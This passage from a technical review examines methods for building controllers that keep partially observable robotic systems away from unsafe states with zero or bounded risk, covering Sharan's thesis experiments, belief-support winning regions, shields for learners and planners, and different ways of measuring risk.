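The only miss is the three-row case in which the robot needs memory. Sharan's conclusion lists the need for a first controller as one of the two main difficulties she met in practice. A first controller is hardest to find in large systems where only a long series of actions and readings can distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

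### The corridor experiments

Sharan first tried her gradient method on the patrol task with four rows. Every controller that met the task's conditions succeeded with probability 1, so the method only had to make the rounds more frequent. She ran it from five random starting points for each controller size. The frequency grew with the number of nodes, which she attributes to the robot remembering which end it is heading for. But the plot's axis only spans 0.0015 to 0.0018 rounds per step, so the extra memory raised the frequency by about a fifth at most.

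She then applied policy iteration to two tasks, and Ahmadi and colleagues report the same two runs. In the first, the robot has to reach cell 6 and stay there without entering the stairwell. Over the roughly 80 iterations plotted, the number of nodes, the discounted reward and the probability of reaching cell 6 within 20 steps all grew. The plots' axes end at eight nodes, a reward of 3 and a probability of 0.6. The reward is hard to interpret because the description gives neither the number of rows nor the discount factor.

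This run began with a controller that chose its actions and next nodes uniformly at random. Sharan correctly notes, in justifying this choice, that a random walk has some chance of reaching cell 6 without entering cell 3, but the zero constraint concerns what happens after the controller reaches cell 6. There, it issues Left with probability 1/5 at every step, so it eventually leaves the cell with probability 1. Every automaton state other than "home" is an avoid state in this task, so the constraint value is 1, the worst possible, instead of 0. If the controller had nodes of both kinds, uniform transitions would also break the ban on returning to the transient group.

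The random controller also fails to meet her looser definition of feasibility, which requires at least one good recurrent class. A robot that keeps wandering at random eventually falls into the stairwell, so its chance of completing the task is zero.

The plots omit the risk, so it is unclear whether the algorithm repaired this fault. If there was only one steady-state node, the first successful improvement could have made it safe. If there were several, the full constraint would have had no solution, because the nodes not being improved would still have been unsafe. The printed condition covers only the node being improved, so it could have allowed the algorithm to repair the nodes one by one. A valid initial controller would have been easy to build. It would issue Stop and stay in the same group after readings 5, 6, 12 and 13, and act at random after all others.

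The second run, on the patrol task with three rows, started with three nodes, two of them steady-state. The controller soon started in a steady-state node, so the algorithm added only steady-state nodes and ended with six nodes, five of them steady-state. The frequency of visits to the repeat states rose with each added node, on a scale that ends at 0.004 visits per step, or one visit in 250 steps. For comparison, a robot that never slipped and always knew its position could travel the length of the top row and back in 20 moves.

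The two works disagree on the origin of the first controller in this run. Sharan credits the heuristic, which misses the three-row case in the table above, while Ahmadi and colleagues credit the bilinear programme. Her account is plausible, because the run used the original corridor, where upward moves can slip sideways. A robot in cell 2 that moves up lands in cell 10, directly above the stairwell, with probability 0.1 and cannot fall on the way. It is enough to forbid Right after readings in columns 1 to 3, Left after readings in columns 3 to 5, and Down after readings in columns 1 to 5. The robot can then still cross in both directions, without any memory. (The same route works with two rows. Sharan rules out two rows because she assumes that the robot can enter cell 10 from the left only by moving right.)

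### The wheel-changing robot

The thesis also applies policy iteration to two tasks based on a challenge by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A two-armed robot has to pick up an impact driver, remove four nuts, put the driver down, take the wheel off its hub and place it on a table. Each attempt to remove a nut succeeds with probability 0.8. Sharan varied the probability that the robot correctly senses whether a nut is still attached, using 1, 0.7 and 0.5. At 0.5, the reading is useless. She also included a version where every attempt to remove a nut succeeds.

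The first task ends when the wheel is on the table. In the second, the robot works on an assembly line. Each time it removes a wheel and puts it down, it must signal in the next step that it is free, and then a new wheel arrives.

Eight yes-or-no facts describe the system, which gives 256 states. Removing states that can never occur and choices that can have no effect made the problem much smaller:

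| | Before reduction | After reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Model states | 256 | 88 |
| Possible readings | 256 | 128 |
| Product states, first task | 512 | 144 |
| Product states, second task | 1,280 | 160 |
| Controller probabilities, for n nodes | 2,816 n² | 288 n² |

Even so, a standard branch-and-bound solver for bilinear problems ran out of memory on these tasks, so Sharan settled for the linear relaxation.

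When the robot could observe the nuts reliably, the algorithm found deterministic controllers, and for the second task a single steady-state node was enough. With unreliable readings, the discounted reward was lower in the first task, and the robot finished wheels much less often in the second. The smallest controllers for the second task had six nodes when readings were correct with probability 0.7 and eight when the readings were useless.

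When the readings are useless, the robot can learn about the nuts only by trying to pull the wheel off. One attempt at each nut removes all four with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, and two attempts at each do so with probability 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85. The eight-node controller chose nuts at random, often tried the same one more than once, and decided at random when to put the driver down. If the wheel was still attached afterwards, the controller went back to the nuts.

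With six nodes in the first task, 0.95 per cent of the controller's probabilities were non-zero, and with eight nodes in the second, 0.91 per cent were. Sharan stresses how low these percentages are, but they are calculated from the problem before reduction. Of the probabilities that remained after reduction, about 9 per cent were non-zero in both tasks. A deterministic controller would have one non-zero probability for each node and reading, or about 7 per cent in the first task and 6 per cent in the second. The controllers were therefore mostly deterministic, with an average of 1.25 possible choices per node and reading in the first task and 1.6 in the second.

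The eight-node result also depended heavily on the initial controller. The algorithm tended to get stuck at a local optimum when it started from a controller built by the heuristic, so Sharan had to start it from a six-node controller from another case study, apparently the first task with equally useless readings.

These tasks provide little evidence about the zero constraint. The first has no avoid states, and Sharan notes that ordinary reward maximisation can solve it. In the second, the only avoid state represents a missed signal. The wheel and the robot's grip determine whether a signal is due, and the robot observes both exactly. Only the nuts are hidden, and they do not affect safety. The patrol is therefore the only policy-iteration run in which the first controller was plausibly valid and safety depended on something the robot could not observe.

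The rising values in all these runs are weak evidence for the method, because every accepted improvement raises the value by construction. Neither work solves the same task with a looser safety constraint or a competing solver for comparison. Even the two methods in the thesis are hard to compare, because the gradient method was tested on patrolling a four-row corridor and policy iteration on a three-row one.

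### Current methods for building controllers

The wheel-changing tasks were small even by the standards of 2014. Sharan notes that solvers that maximised reward over a sample of beliefs could already handle hundreds of thousands of states, but gave no guarantees for temporal-logic tasks. Much recent work tries to handle problems that large and also formally check the finished controller.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) first train a neural network that has its own memory, using fast parallel simulations of the known model. They then build a finite-state controller that imitates the network, either by learning an automaton from samples of its behaviour or by training a simpler network whose memory has a limited number of states. The model checker Storm then computes the controller's exact value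 in the POMDP. Their training does not require listing all possible beliefs or searching through all possible controllers, and they report better results than existing solvers on problems with large state spaces.

They also extend the method to a set of possible models. After each round of training, a second tool, PAYNT, finds the model in which the current controller performs worst, and the next round includes that model. Sharan had listed errors in the model as an open problem for her approach.

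The method in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* learns a deterministic controller by querying a planner for its action after selected histories. Storm then checks whether the probability of staying safe forever exceeds a chosen threshold. If it does not, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. The method looks for a point in these runs where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and uses it to refine the controller.

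In one example, a robot moves on a grid of 12 cells and must stay safe with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The first controller always moves right and leaves the grid after four successful moves, which is too risky. The second has four nodes, moves right three times and then goes up and down between safe cells. It is safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which meets the requirement.

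The method is guaranteed to finish only if the planner's behaviour meets the threshold with some margin and fits into a finite-state controller. For pure safety tasks, some finite-state controller exceeds the threshold whenever any controller does. The dangerous gate does not contradict this, because the robot there must also keep passing the gate. The threshold must be below 1, so the guarantee always leaves a positive risk budget.

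*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* plans while the system is running, using beliefs instead of a fixed number of nodes. It computes a lower bound on the probability of completing a temporal-logic task. Once the system reaches a belief from which some policy guarantees success, the planner can switch to that policy.

| Method | Type of controller | What the method establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sharan; Ahmadi and colleagues | randomised, grows node by node | rising discounted reward; zero risk only if the relaxation happens to be exact |
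| *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* | deterministic, fixed number of nodes | computed probabilities for each candidate |
| Hudák and colleagues | randomised, imitates a neural network | exact value of the finished controller |
| *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* | deterministic, learned from a planner | probability of safety above a threshold below 1 |
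| *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* | planner that uses beliefs | lower bound on the probability of success |

A final test for zero risk would have been cheap even for Sharan's eight-node controller, whose closed-loop chain has only 1,280 states.

The same test would work on a controller that imitates a neural network, but such a controller may well fail it. The network chooses its actions at random, so the controller can copy a dangerous action that has a tiny probability. That action would barely change the controller's value, but the risk would no longer be zero. One would have to delete such actions and evaluate the controller again.

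## Enforcing zero exactly by analysing which states can be reached

The Poisson equation gives the exact long-run risk, but whether that risk is zero depends only on the controller's support. Every finite path into an avoid state has positive probability, so the risk is zero exactly when no such path exists.

A graph search can check whether a finished controller is safe, as described earlier. Finding the best safe controller is harder because of the shape of the set of safe controllers.

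### Why the safe controllers do not form a convex set

For each node and reading, the probabilities of the controller's choices add up to 1. With two choices, the possible probabilities form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. Forbidding a choice leaves only an end of the segment or an edge of the triangle, which are called faces. A face of the space of all controllers consists of the controllers that never make certain choices.

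If a controller is safe, so is every controller with the same support or a subset of it, because removing choices cannot create new paths. The safe controllers therefore form a union of whole faces, one for each safe support, and such a union is usually not convex.

For example, a robot at a fork goes left with probability x and right otherwise. Each branch leads to a dark room, and the robot gets the same reading in both. There it moves forward with probability y and turns back otherwise. Its controller has a single node, so y is the same in both rooms. Entering the left room earns a reward of 2, and entering the right room earns 1. Moving forward earns another 2 in the right room but leads into a pit in the left room.

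The risk is xy, so a safe controller can let the robot go left or continue in the dark, but not both. In the square of all pairs (x, y), the safe controllers are those on the edges x = 0 and y = 0. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are safe, but their midpoint has a risk of ¼.

The best safe controller, at (0, 1), earns 3. A method that starts at (1, 0) earns 2 and can stay safe only by moving along the edge y = 0, where every step lowers the reward. It therefore stays at (1, 0), much as the earlier linear programme never leaves its current safe set. Trying every face is infeasible in larger problems. For example, a three-node controller for the four-row corridor has 84 combinations of node and reading with 15 choices each, which gives about 10³⁷⁹ supports.

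### Remembering where the system might be

The conflict at the fork arises only because the controller doesn't store which way it went. If it does, it can follow the rule of never pressing on in the left room. This rule loses nothing and leaves all other choices free, so a single face contains every useful controller.

In general, the controller should remember the belief support, the set of states the system might be in. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) explain in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that two beliefs with the same support are either both safe to start from or both unsafe, whatever probabilities they assign to those states. The exact method for banning avoid states completely has five steps.

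1. List all non-empty sets of states and delete those that contain an avoid state.
2. For each remaining set B, each action α and each reading o that can follow, compute the next support: B′ = { s′ : O(o|s′) > 0 and T(s′|s,α) > 0 for some s in B }.
3. Allow α in B only if every B′ that can follow is still on the list. If B has no allowed action, delete it.
4. Repeat step 3 until a round deletes nothing.
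5. Maximise reward using only the allowed actions.

The remaining sets form the winning region. From any of them, the controller can always choose an action that keeps it in the region, so it never has to enter an avoid state. From a deleted set, every policy has some chance of reaching an avoid state. A policy is therefore safe if and only if it uses only allowed actions.

Step 5 is an ordinary POMDP problem with fewer actions. If the reward is discounted, one can plan for N steps and then take any allowed action forever. With rewards of at most 1 per step, this loses at most βᴺ/(1 − β).

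### A small example

Adding a lift to the two-room model from the section on convex programmes illustrates the deletions. The robot has no useful sensor and starts in Hall. Action *a* leads from Hall to Room A and back, and *b* does the same for Room B. Any other action in a room leads to Pit, the avoid state. A third action, *c*, leads from Hall to the lift, and every action there leads to Room A or Room B with probability ½ each.

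| Belief support | Next support under *a* | Under *b* | Under *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Hall} | {Room A} | {Room B} | {Lift} |
| {Room A} | {Hall} | {Pit} | {Pit} |
| {Room B} | {Pit} | {Hall} | {Pit} |
| {Lift} | {Room A, Room B} | {Room A, Room B} | {Room A, Room B} |
| {Room A, Room B} | {Hall, Pit} | {Hall, Pit} | {Pit} |

The first round deletes {Room A, Room B}, because every action there may lead to the pit. The second round deletes {Lift}, which can lead only to that set. The third forbids *c* in Hall but keeps {Hall}, which still has two allowed actions. After that nothing changes.

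Suppose each visit to Room A earns 1, each visit to Room B earns 2 and each visit to the lift earns 5, with β = 0.9. The best safe policy alternates between Hall and Room B and earns about 9.5. A coin toss between *a* and *b* in Hall was fatal for the controller with one node, but it is also safe now because the controller stores the outcome.

If the light always showed the correct room, the lift would lead to {Room A} or {Room B}, both of which are safe, so the analysis would keep {Lift}. Taking the lift on every round would then earn about 21.1.

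In the three-row corridor where up and down moves never slip, the method also finds the controller that Sharan's heuristic missed. After a move to the right from cell 15, the support contains at most cells 9 and 16. Moving up reduces it to cell 16, so the next move to the right is safe.

### How large the calculation gets

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is 268,435,455 for the 28 cells of the four-row corridor. Every algorithm for this problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

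Most of these sets never occur. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) reduced the running time of an exact method to exponential only in the size of the largest reachable support, which is often small. In the corridor, each reading can come from at most nine cells, so a support contains at most nine cells after a reading. This leaves at most 28 × 511 = 14,308 supports.

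### Which long-run tasks an algorithm can decide

The table concerns whether some controller succeeds with probability 1. A complete ban is the simplest case. For other tasks, Chatterjee and colleagues showed in an earlier paper on parity objectives that the answer depends on how much memory the controller may use.

| Task | Unlimited memory | Finite memory | Is the belief support enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
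| Never enter an avoid state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| Reach a goal | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| Visit repeat states infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| Enter avoid states only finitely often | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | no |
| Any temporal-logic task | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | no |

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the failure in the fourth row. The system has two states, q0 and q1, and gives the controller no information. It reaches q1 with probability 1, and no controller can ensure that it eventually stops visiting q1. The belief support soon becomes {q0, q1} and stays that way. An analysis based on supports has to count this set as either good or bad. If it counts the set as good, it wrongly reports success, but counting such sets as bad gives wrong answers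 in other models.

The missing information is about long-run behaviour. In the method by Chatterjee and colleagues, the controller also stores, for each state the system might be in, whether that state and the current memory together belong to a recurrent class. This is finer than Sharan's division into transient and steady-state nodes, which gives each node a single label for all states. It also requires a much larger memory. The bound for the fourth row is 2⁶ⁿ nodes, or about a billion for a model with five states.

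Sharan's own aim, that no avoid state follows a rewarded visit, belongs in the first row. One can give the controller a switch that it may use once to declare that it has settled. Visits to repeat states earn a reward only after the switch, and the first rewarded visit turns on the flag described earlier. The controller must then never enter an avoid state while the flag is on, which is a complete ban in a model with at most three times as many states. The five steps solve this problem without testing pairs that never occur, and they can come as close as desired to the best discounted reward, though the number of supports may be exponential.

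Under a complete ban, either some policy has zero risk or every policy's risk is at least some fixed positive number. This is because, if k rounds of deletion remove the starting support, every policy has a path of at most k steps into an avoid state. For example, a robot that starts in the lift has a risk of at least ½. No such lower bound holds for the dangerous gate, which the robot must also keep passing.

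When a task includes a goal, it is undecidable whether the probability of success can come arbitrarily close to 1, although it is decidable whether it can be exactly 1. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) show in *Revealing POMDPs* that if each visited state has a positive chance of being announced to the controller, both questions are decidable and have the same answer for every temporal-logic task. The best probability of success can also be approximated in exponential time. Belly and colleagues had already shown that belief supports are enough to decide success with probability 1 in these models. The corridor is not such a model, because no reading identifies a cell with certainty.

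Two papers from 2026 extended the range of solvable models. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* uses belief supports to approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in a class of models where infinitely many beliefs can occur, and its algorithm takes triply exponential time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* studies long-run average rewards. One of its proofs uses a strategy that keeps the system safe in the same way as above, by choosing for each support an action that never leads out of a closed set.

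### Finding winning regions with a SAT solver

Listing every support is often impossible, so several methods search for safe policies directly. They use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) introduced this approach in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*. For a controller without memory, the formula has one variable for each reading and action, which is true if the controller may choose that action, and one for each state, which is true if the system can get there. The formula requires that

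- the controller has at least one action for every reading,
- every state that can follow a reachable state is also reachable,
- no avoid state is reachable,
- a path leads from every reachable state to the goal.

This problem is only NP-complete, but a controller without memory may not exist. The user can add memory by enlarging the model, but has to guess how much is needed.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia avoid the guess by building up the winning region from simple policies. In one example, a small maze has five cells in the top row and a leg of two cells hanging from each end and from the middle. The bottom of the middle leg is the goal, and the bottoms of the outer legs are avoid states. The robot senses only which directions have neighbouring cells, so the upper cells of all three legs look the same. If it starts in an outer leg, it has to go up there but down in the middle leg, which is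 impossible without memory.

From the top corners, however, a policy without memory works. It moves inwards from the corner, then left or right at random until it reaches the middle, and then down. The solver finds this policy first. The method then adds a shortcut for following this policy from the current point, and runs the solver again. From the outer legs, a policy can now go up once and take the shortcut. The method repeats this until the solver finds nothing new. It stores only the largest supports it has found, because every subset of a winning support is also winning.

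On 12 benchmark problems, this method finished within the 15-minute limit every time. A standard model checker applied to the belief supports solved only three. Some results were:

| Problem | States | Belief supports | Supports in the region found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a valuable rock | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 |
| Keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 |
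| Intercept another agent | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 |
| Cross a grid with traps | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |

The method builds the region by adding supports it can prove safe instead of deleting unsafe ones, so the region is always safe but may leave out some safe supports. On these benchmarks, the regions it found still matched the largest possible ones.

### Shields for planners and learners

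Once a winning region is known, one can combine it with any method that maximises reward. A shield tracks the belief support and blocks every action that could lead out of the region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Without a shield, the program has to enter avoid states before it can learn to avoid them. Giving it the belief support as extra information does not solve this, because the support describes what may have happened so far, not what an action may lead to.

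A shield cannot force progress, so the robot could stay safe forever without reaching its goal. For tasks with a goal, the region must therefore also offer a path to the goal from every support. The learner then reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action, as most learning methods do because they choose partly at random. Carr and colleagues also found that the learner stayed safe in their tests when they phased out the shield after training. Phasing it out removes the guarantee of zero risk, however, because the learner may then choose a previously blocked action with a tiny probability.

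*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures. The shield checks either only the next action or every action in the simulations. Checking every simulated action keeps the planner from choosing an action for rewards it could earn only by acting unsafely later.

However, POMCP represents a belief by a sample of states, which can miss a dangerous one. A random sample of 1,000 states omits a state with probability 0.001 about 37 per cent of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the first variant but not for the second, which they describe as safe although it uses the same kind of sample. Enforcing a zero-probability constraint requires the exact support of the belief, which step 2 can compute without sampling.

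Shields are still hard to compute for large models. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each. A grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible supports. Dividing it into four quadrants of 16 cells reduces the total to 262,140, although this count omits the cells just across each border, which the method also includes. Carr and colleagues report safe learning in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

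The borders need care because the union of two safe supports is not always safe. In the lift example, {Room A} and {Room B} are both safe, but {Room A, Room B} is not. The shields therefore have to exchange information about where the robot might be.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a shield for environments with other moving agents. It predicts where they may go and recomputes the winning regions at each step. The shield does not apply beyond the prediction horizon, so it does not guarantee zero risk in the long run.

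### What each method has to know

The winning region depends only on which transitions and readings are possible, so a designer can compute it before measuring any probabilities. Sharan's equations, by contrast, use every probability in the model.

How accurate this information has to be depends on the task. For a complete ban, Carr and colleagues showed in 2022 that a list of possible transitions is good enough if it omits none. Extra entries only make the supports larger and the shield more cautious. For a task with a goal, the list must be exact, because an extra entry could suggest a path to the goal that does not exist. (The sentence that introduces the first result in the 2022 paper has the direction the wrong way round, as does a formula in the 2025 paper. The formal definition in the 2022 paper is correct.)

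Three papers assume less prior knowledge and give weaker guarantees. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) assume the designer knows how the system moves but must estimate the sensor's error rates from labelled examples. Their shield tracks a set of beliefs consistent with the estimates. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cover systems whose state the controller can see. The adaptive method assumes a known list of possible transitions and learns their probabilities during operation. The robust method can also learn the list if the designer supplies a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition.

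| Method | Required knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Winning region for a complete ban | a list that omits no possible transition | zero risk |
| Winning region for a task with a goal | the exact list of possible transitions | zero risk, and success with probability 1 under a fair policy |
| Scarbro and Mangal | the system's dynamics and labelled sensor data | with high probability, a minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps |
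| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | the exact list, but no probabilities | a limit on the probability of failure |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | sampled transitions, and either the exact list or a minimum probability | a limit on the probability of failure, with high confidence |

### When a zero is not exactly zero

Chatterjee and colleagues list insensitivity to errors in the probabilities as an advantage of this kind of analysis. This holds only if the errors leave every positive probability positive and every zero probability at zero. The method uses only whether each probability is zero, so an arbitrarily small change from zero to positive, or the reverse, can reverse its answer.

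Suppose the light outside the lift shows the correct room 99 per cent of the time. Either reading is now possible in either room, so the support after the lift is {Room A, Room B}, as if there were no light. The method therefore forbids the lift, and the best safe reward falls from 21.1 to 9.5. The same happens even if the light is wrong only once in a billion times. In general, if a fault can produce any reading in any state, readings never rule out a state, and the safety analysis has to treat the robot as blind.

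Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the designer sets a probability to zero but its true value is one in a million, the shield allows the action and the guarantee fails. A robot that takes this action a million times has a 63 per cent probability of failing at least once.

Some zero probabilities are well founded, such as that of a wheeled robot crossing a wall. Others mean only that nobody has seen the event. If 1,000 trials produce no slip, a slip rate of 0.3 per cent is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent confidence level, and no finite number of trials shows that the rate is zero. If we assume that any possible slip has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing it in 1,000 trials is about 0.00004. Even under that assumption, the trials rule out a slip only with high confidence.

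The method also gives no credit for accumulating evidence. Suppose that a machine part is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and that a cracked part breaks with probability ½ at each step. After 50 steps without a break, a crack is extremely unlikely, but it remains in the belief support. In half of all runs the part never breaks, and yet the support never becomes a winning one. (A lemma in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* gives such runs probability zero, which is wrong in this example. The theorem it supports, that finite memory is enough to exceed a safety threshold, still holds but needs a different proof.)

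### Controllers for uncertain probabilities

The usual way to handle doubts about a model is to use a robust controller, which has to work for a range of probabilities. An uncertain or robust POMDP gives an interval for each transition probability, such as 0.05 to 0.15 for a slip, and evaluates the controller under the worst probabilities in those intervals.

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) compute such controllers in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*. Requiring a minimum reward for every possible set of probabilities gives infinitely many constraints. But finding the worst probabilities for each state is a small linear programme, and replacing it with its dual leaves finitely many constraints. As in the group's later work, the method approximates the remaining products of choices and rewards linearly, then checks the result exactly, here against the worst case.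 It solves problems with hundreds of thousands of states, including one in which a spacecraft must avoid other objects.

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two steps. The first trains a neural network on the current model and extracts a finite-state controller from it. The second finds the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for this controller and uses them as the next model. Extracting a controller makes it possible to compute the worst-case result exactly, which can't be done for the network alone.

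Neither method addresses the problem of false zeros. Both assume that each interval either lies strictly above zero or contains only zero. All models in the range therefore have the same possible transitions, so a controller with zero risk in one has zero risk in all. For a zero constraint, this robustness adds nothing to ordinary graph analysis. As in their later work, Cubuktepe and colleagues also require every action to keep a positive probability, so their method cannot remove a dangerous action.

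An interval from 0 to 0.001 would express the doubt properly. To guarantee safety in the worst case, the graph analysis has to count such a transition as possible when it leads towards an avoid state and as absent when the robot needs it to reach its goal. The analysis can apply both rules, but the winning region shrinks with every transition the designer is unwilling to exclude. If every action might lead to an avoid state with tiny probability, the region is empty, and no controller can satisfy the zero constraint, however much memory it has.

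## Allowing a small probability of failure

When no controller can satisfy the zero-probability constraint, the designer has to accept a risk budget δ, and the controller maximises reward within that budget. The designer can measure risk in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two controllers counts as safer.

### Four ways to measure the risk

Let τ be the step at which the system first enters an avoid state, with τ = ∞ if it never does. The common constraints are:

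| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Limit on the long-run risk | Pr(τ < ∞) ≤ δ |
| Chance constraint over N steps | Pr(τ ≤ N) ≤ δ |
| Limit on expected discounted cost | E[ Σₜ βᵗ c(sₜ,αₜ) ] ≤ δ |
| Limit on long-run frequency | lim (1/n) · E[steps in avoid states among the first n] ≤ δ |

A POMDP with the third kind of limit is called a constrained POMDP. The designer chooses the costs c(s,α) ≥ 0, which can represent damage or battery use as well as risk. If the only cost is a cost of 1 on first entering an avoid state, the expected cost is E[β^τ], the discounted risk.

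Three controllers illustrate how much these measures differ. The first enters an avoid state with probability 0.001 at every step. The second fails with probability 0.05 at step 1 and is safe from then on. The third fails with probability 0.5 at step 500 and is safe at all other times. The last column assumes that the system leaves an avoid state after one step.

| Controller | Long-run risk | Risk within 1,000 steps | Discounted risk, β = 0.99 | Long-run frequency |
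|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Early gamble | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Late gamble | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.1, the leak satisfies the limits on discounted risk and frequency, although the controller is certain to fail eventually. The late gamble has the lowest discounted risk of the three, because a failure at step 500 is weighted by β⁵⁰⁰, which is only 0.0066. Discounting makes sense for reward that is worth more when it comes sooner, but a crash at step 500 is as bad as one at step 1. Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, also object that methods that discount the cost cannot enforce a limit on the probability of an event.

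Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, show a similar effect in a simulated pendulum. They computed the set of starting points from which a controller can keep the pendulum within limits on angle and speed forever, with probability 1. An approximation with a discount factor of about 0.99 per step gave a slightly larger set, and one with 0.97 a clearly larger set. From the extra points, every controller has a positive probability of leaving the limits. (Even the undiscounted set is safe only in their model, which estimates each transition from 100 random samples and can therefore miss rare events.)

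Chance constraints can allow a large total risk if the planner keeps renewing them. Suppose the planner limits the risk of failure to 0.01 over the next 100 steps, and makes a new plan with the same limit every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the total risk can be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The effect of the frequency limit depends on what happens after a failure. If avoid states are absorbing, the long-run frequency equals the long-run risk, by Sharan's lemma. If the system can leave them, it can visit them repeatedly with zero frequency, and with unlimited memory it can even visit them infinitely often with zero frequency. *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021) gives an example in which a controller takes a certain action with probability 1/n at step n. The controller takes the action only about 14 times in the first million steps, and the frequency tends to zero, but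 with probability 1 it takes the action infinitely often. No finite-state controller can do this, because any action it takes infinitely often has positive frequency.

### Leaks that a solver cannot see

Numerical solvers accept small violations of each constraint, typically around 10⁻⁶. If a policy has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failure per step, its discounted risk is just under 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.99, so the solver treats it as zero. Yet a robot following that policy at ten steps per second will more likely than not fail within four months.

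Using the Poisson equation instead of a discounted cost does not help. If a state leaks with probability p into an absorbing avoid state and otherwise stays put, its risk must satisfy

u = (1 − p) u + p · 1,

and the only solution is u = 1. But u = 0 violates the equation by only p. With p = 10⁻⁸ and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver accepts a risk of 0 where the true risk is 1. A smaller tolerance only lowers the size of the leak that gets through. Ruling out every leak takes the graph check described earlier.

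### Linear programmes when the state is visible

If the controller can see the state, a linear programme can enforce a risk budget. For discounted problems, the unknowns are the occupancy measures x(s,α), each of which is the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action α in state s. Let ι(s) be the probability of starting in s. The programme maximises Σ r(s) x(s,α) subject to

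Σ_α x(s′,α) = ι(s′) + β Σₛ Σ_α T(s′|s,α) x(s,α) for every s′

Σₛ Σ_α c(s,α) x(s,α) ≤ δ

x ≥ 0

The equation balances departures from s′ against arrivals. Reward and cost are both linear in x, so the budget is one more linear constraint. The controller takes action α in state s with probability x(s,α) / Σ x(s,α′), where the sum runs over all actions α′. It needs no memory, but it may have to choose at random.

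A limit on long-run risk needs two sets of unknowns. In the programme that Omidi and colleagues use, z(s,α) is the long-run frequency of each state and action, and y(s,α) describes how the system gets from its starting point to its long-run behaviour. After one makes the avoid states absorbing, the conditions are

Σ_α z(s′,α) = Σₛ Σ_α T(s′|s,α) z(s,α)

Σ_α z(s′,α) + Σ_α y(s′,α) = ι(s′) + Σₛ Σ_α T(s′|s,α) y(s,α)

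Σ z(s,α) ≤ δ, summed over the avoid states

z ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

This programme gives the best achievable value, but a controller without memory may not reach it. Suppose a robot can either wait or try to reach its goal. Each try succeeds with probability 0.08, ends in a pit with probability 0.02, and otherwise changes nothing. A controller that tries with any fixed positive probability at each step eventually reaches the goal or the pit, so its risk of ending in the pit is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. With a risk budget of 0.1, the only permitted controller without memory is the one that waits forever.

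The optimal policy tosses a coin once, at the start, then either tries at every step or waits forever. Its risk is 0.1, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.4. Omidi and colleagues prove that the loss from having no memory can come arbitrarily close to 1. If a robot that keeps trying ends in the pit one time in a hundred and the allowed risk is 0.0099, a policy that randomly decides at the start whether to keep trying, and does so in 99 per cent of runs, reaches the goal with probability 0.98, while the best controller without memory never moves.

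In general, their optimal policy follows one memoryless rule, then switches to another at a random moment and stays with it, which requires only one extra bit of memory. Sharan's finite-state controllers can also choose between policies at random, because they draw their starting node from the distribution κ.

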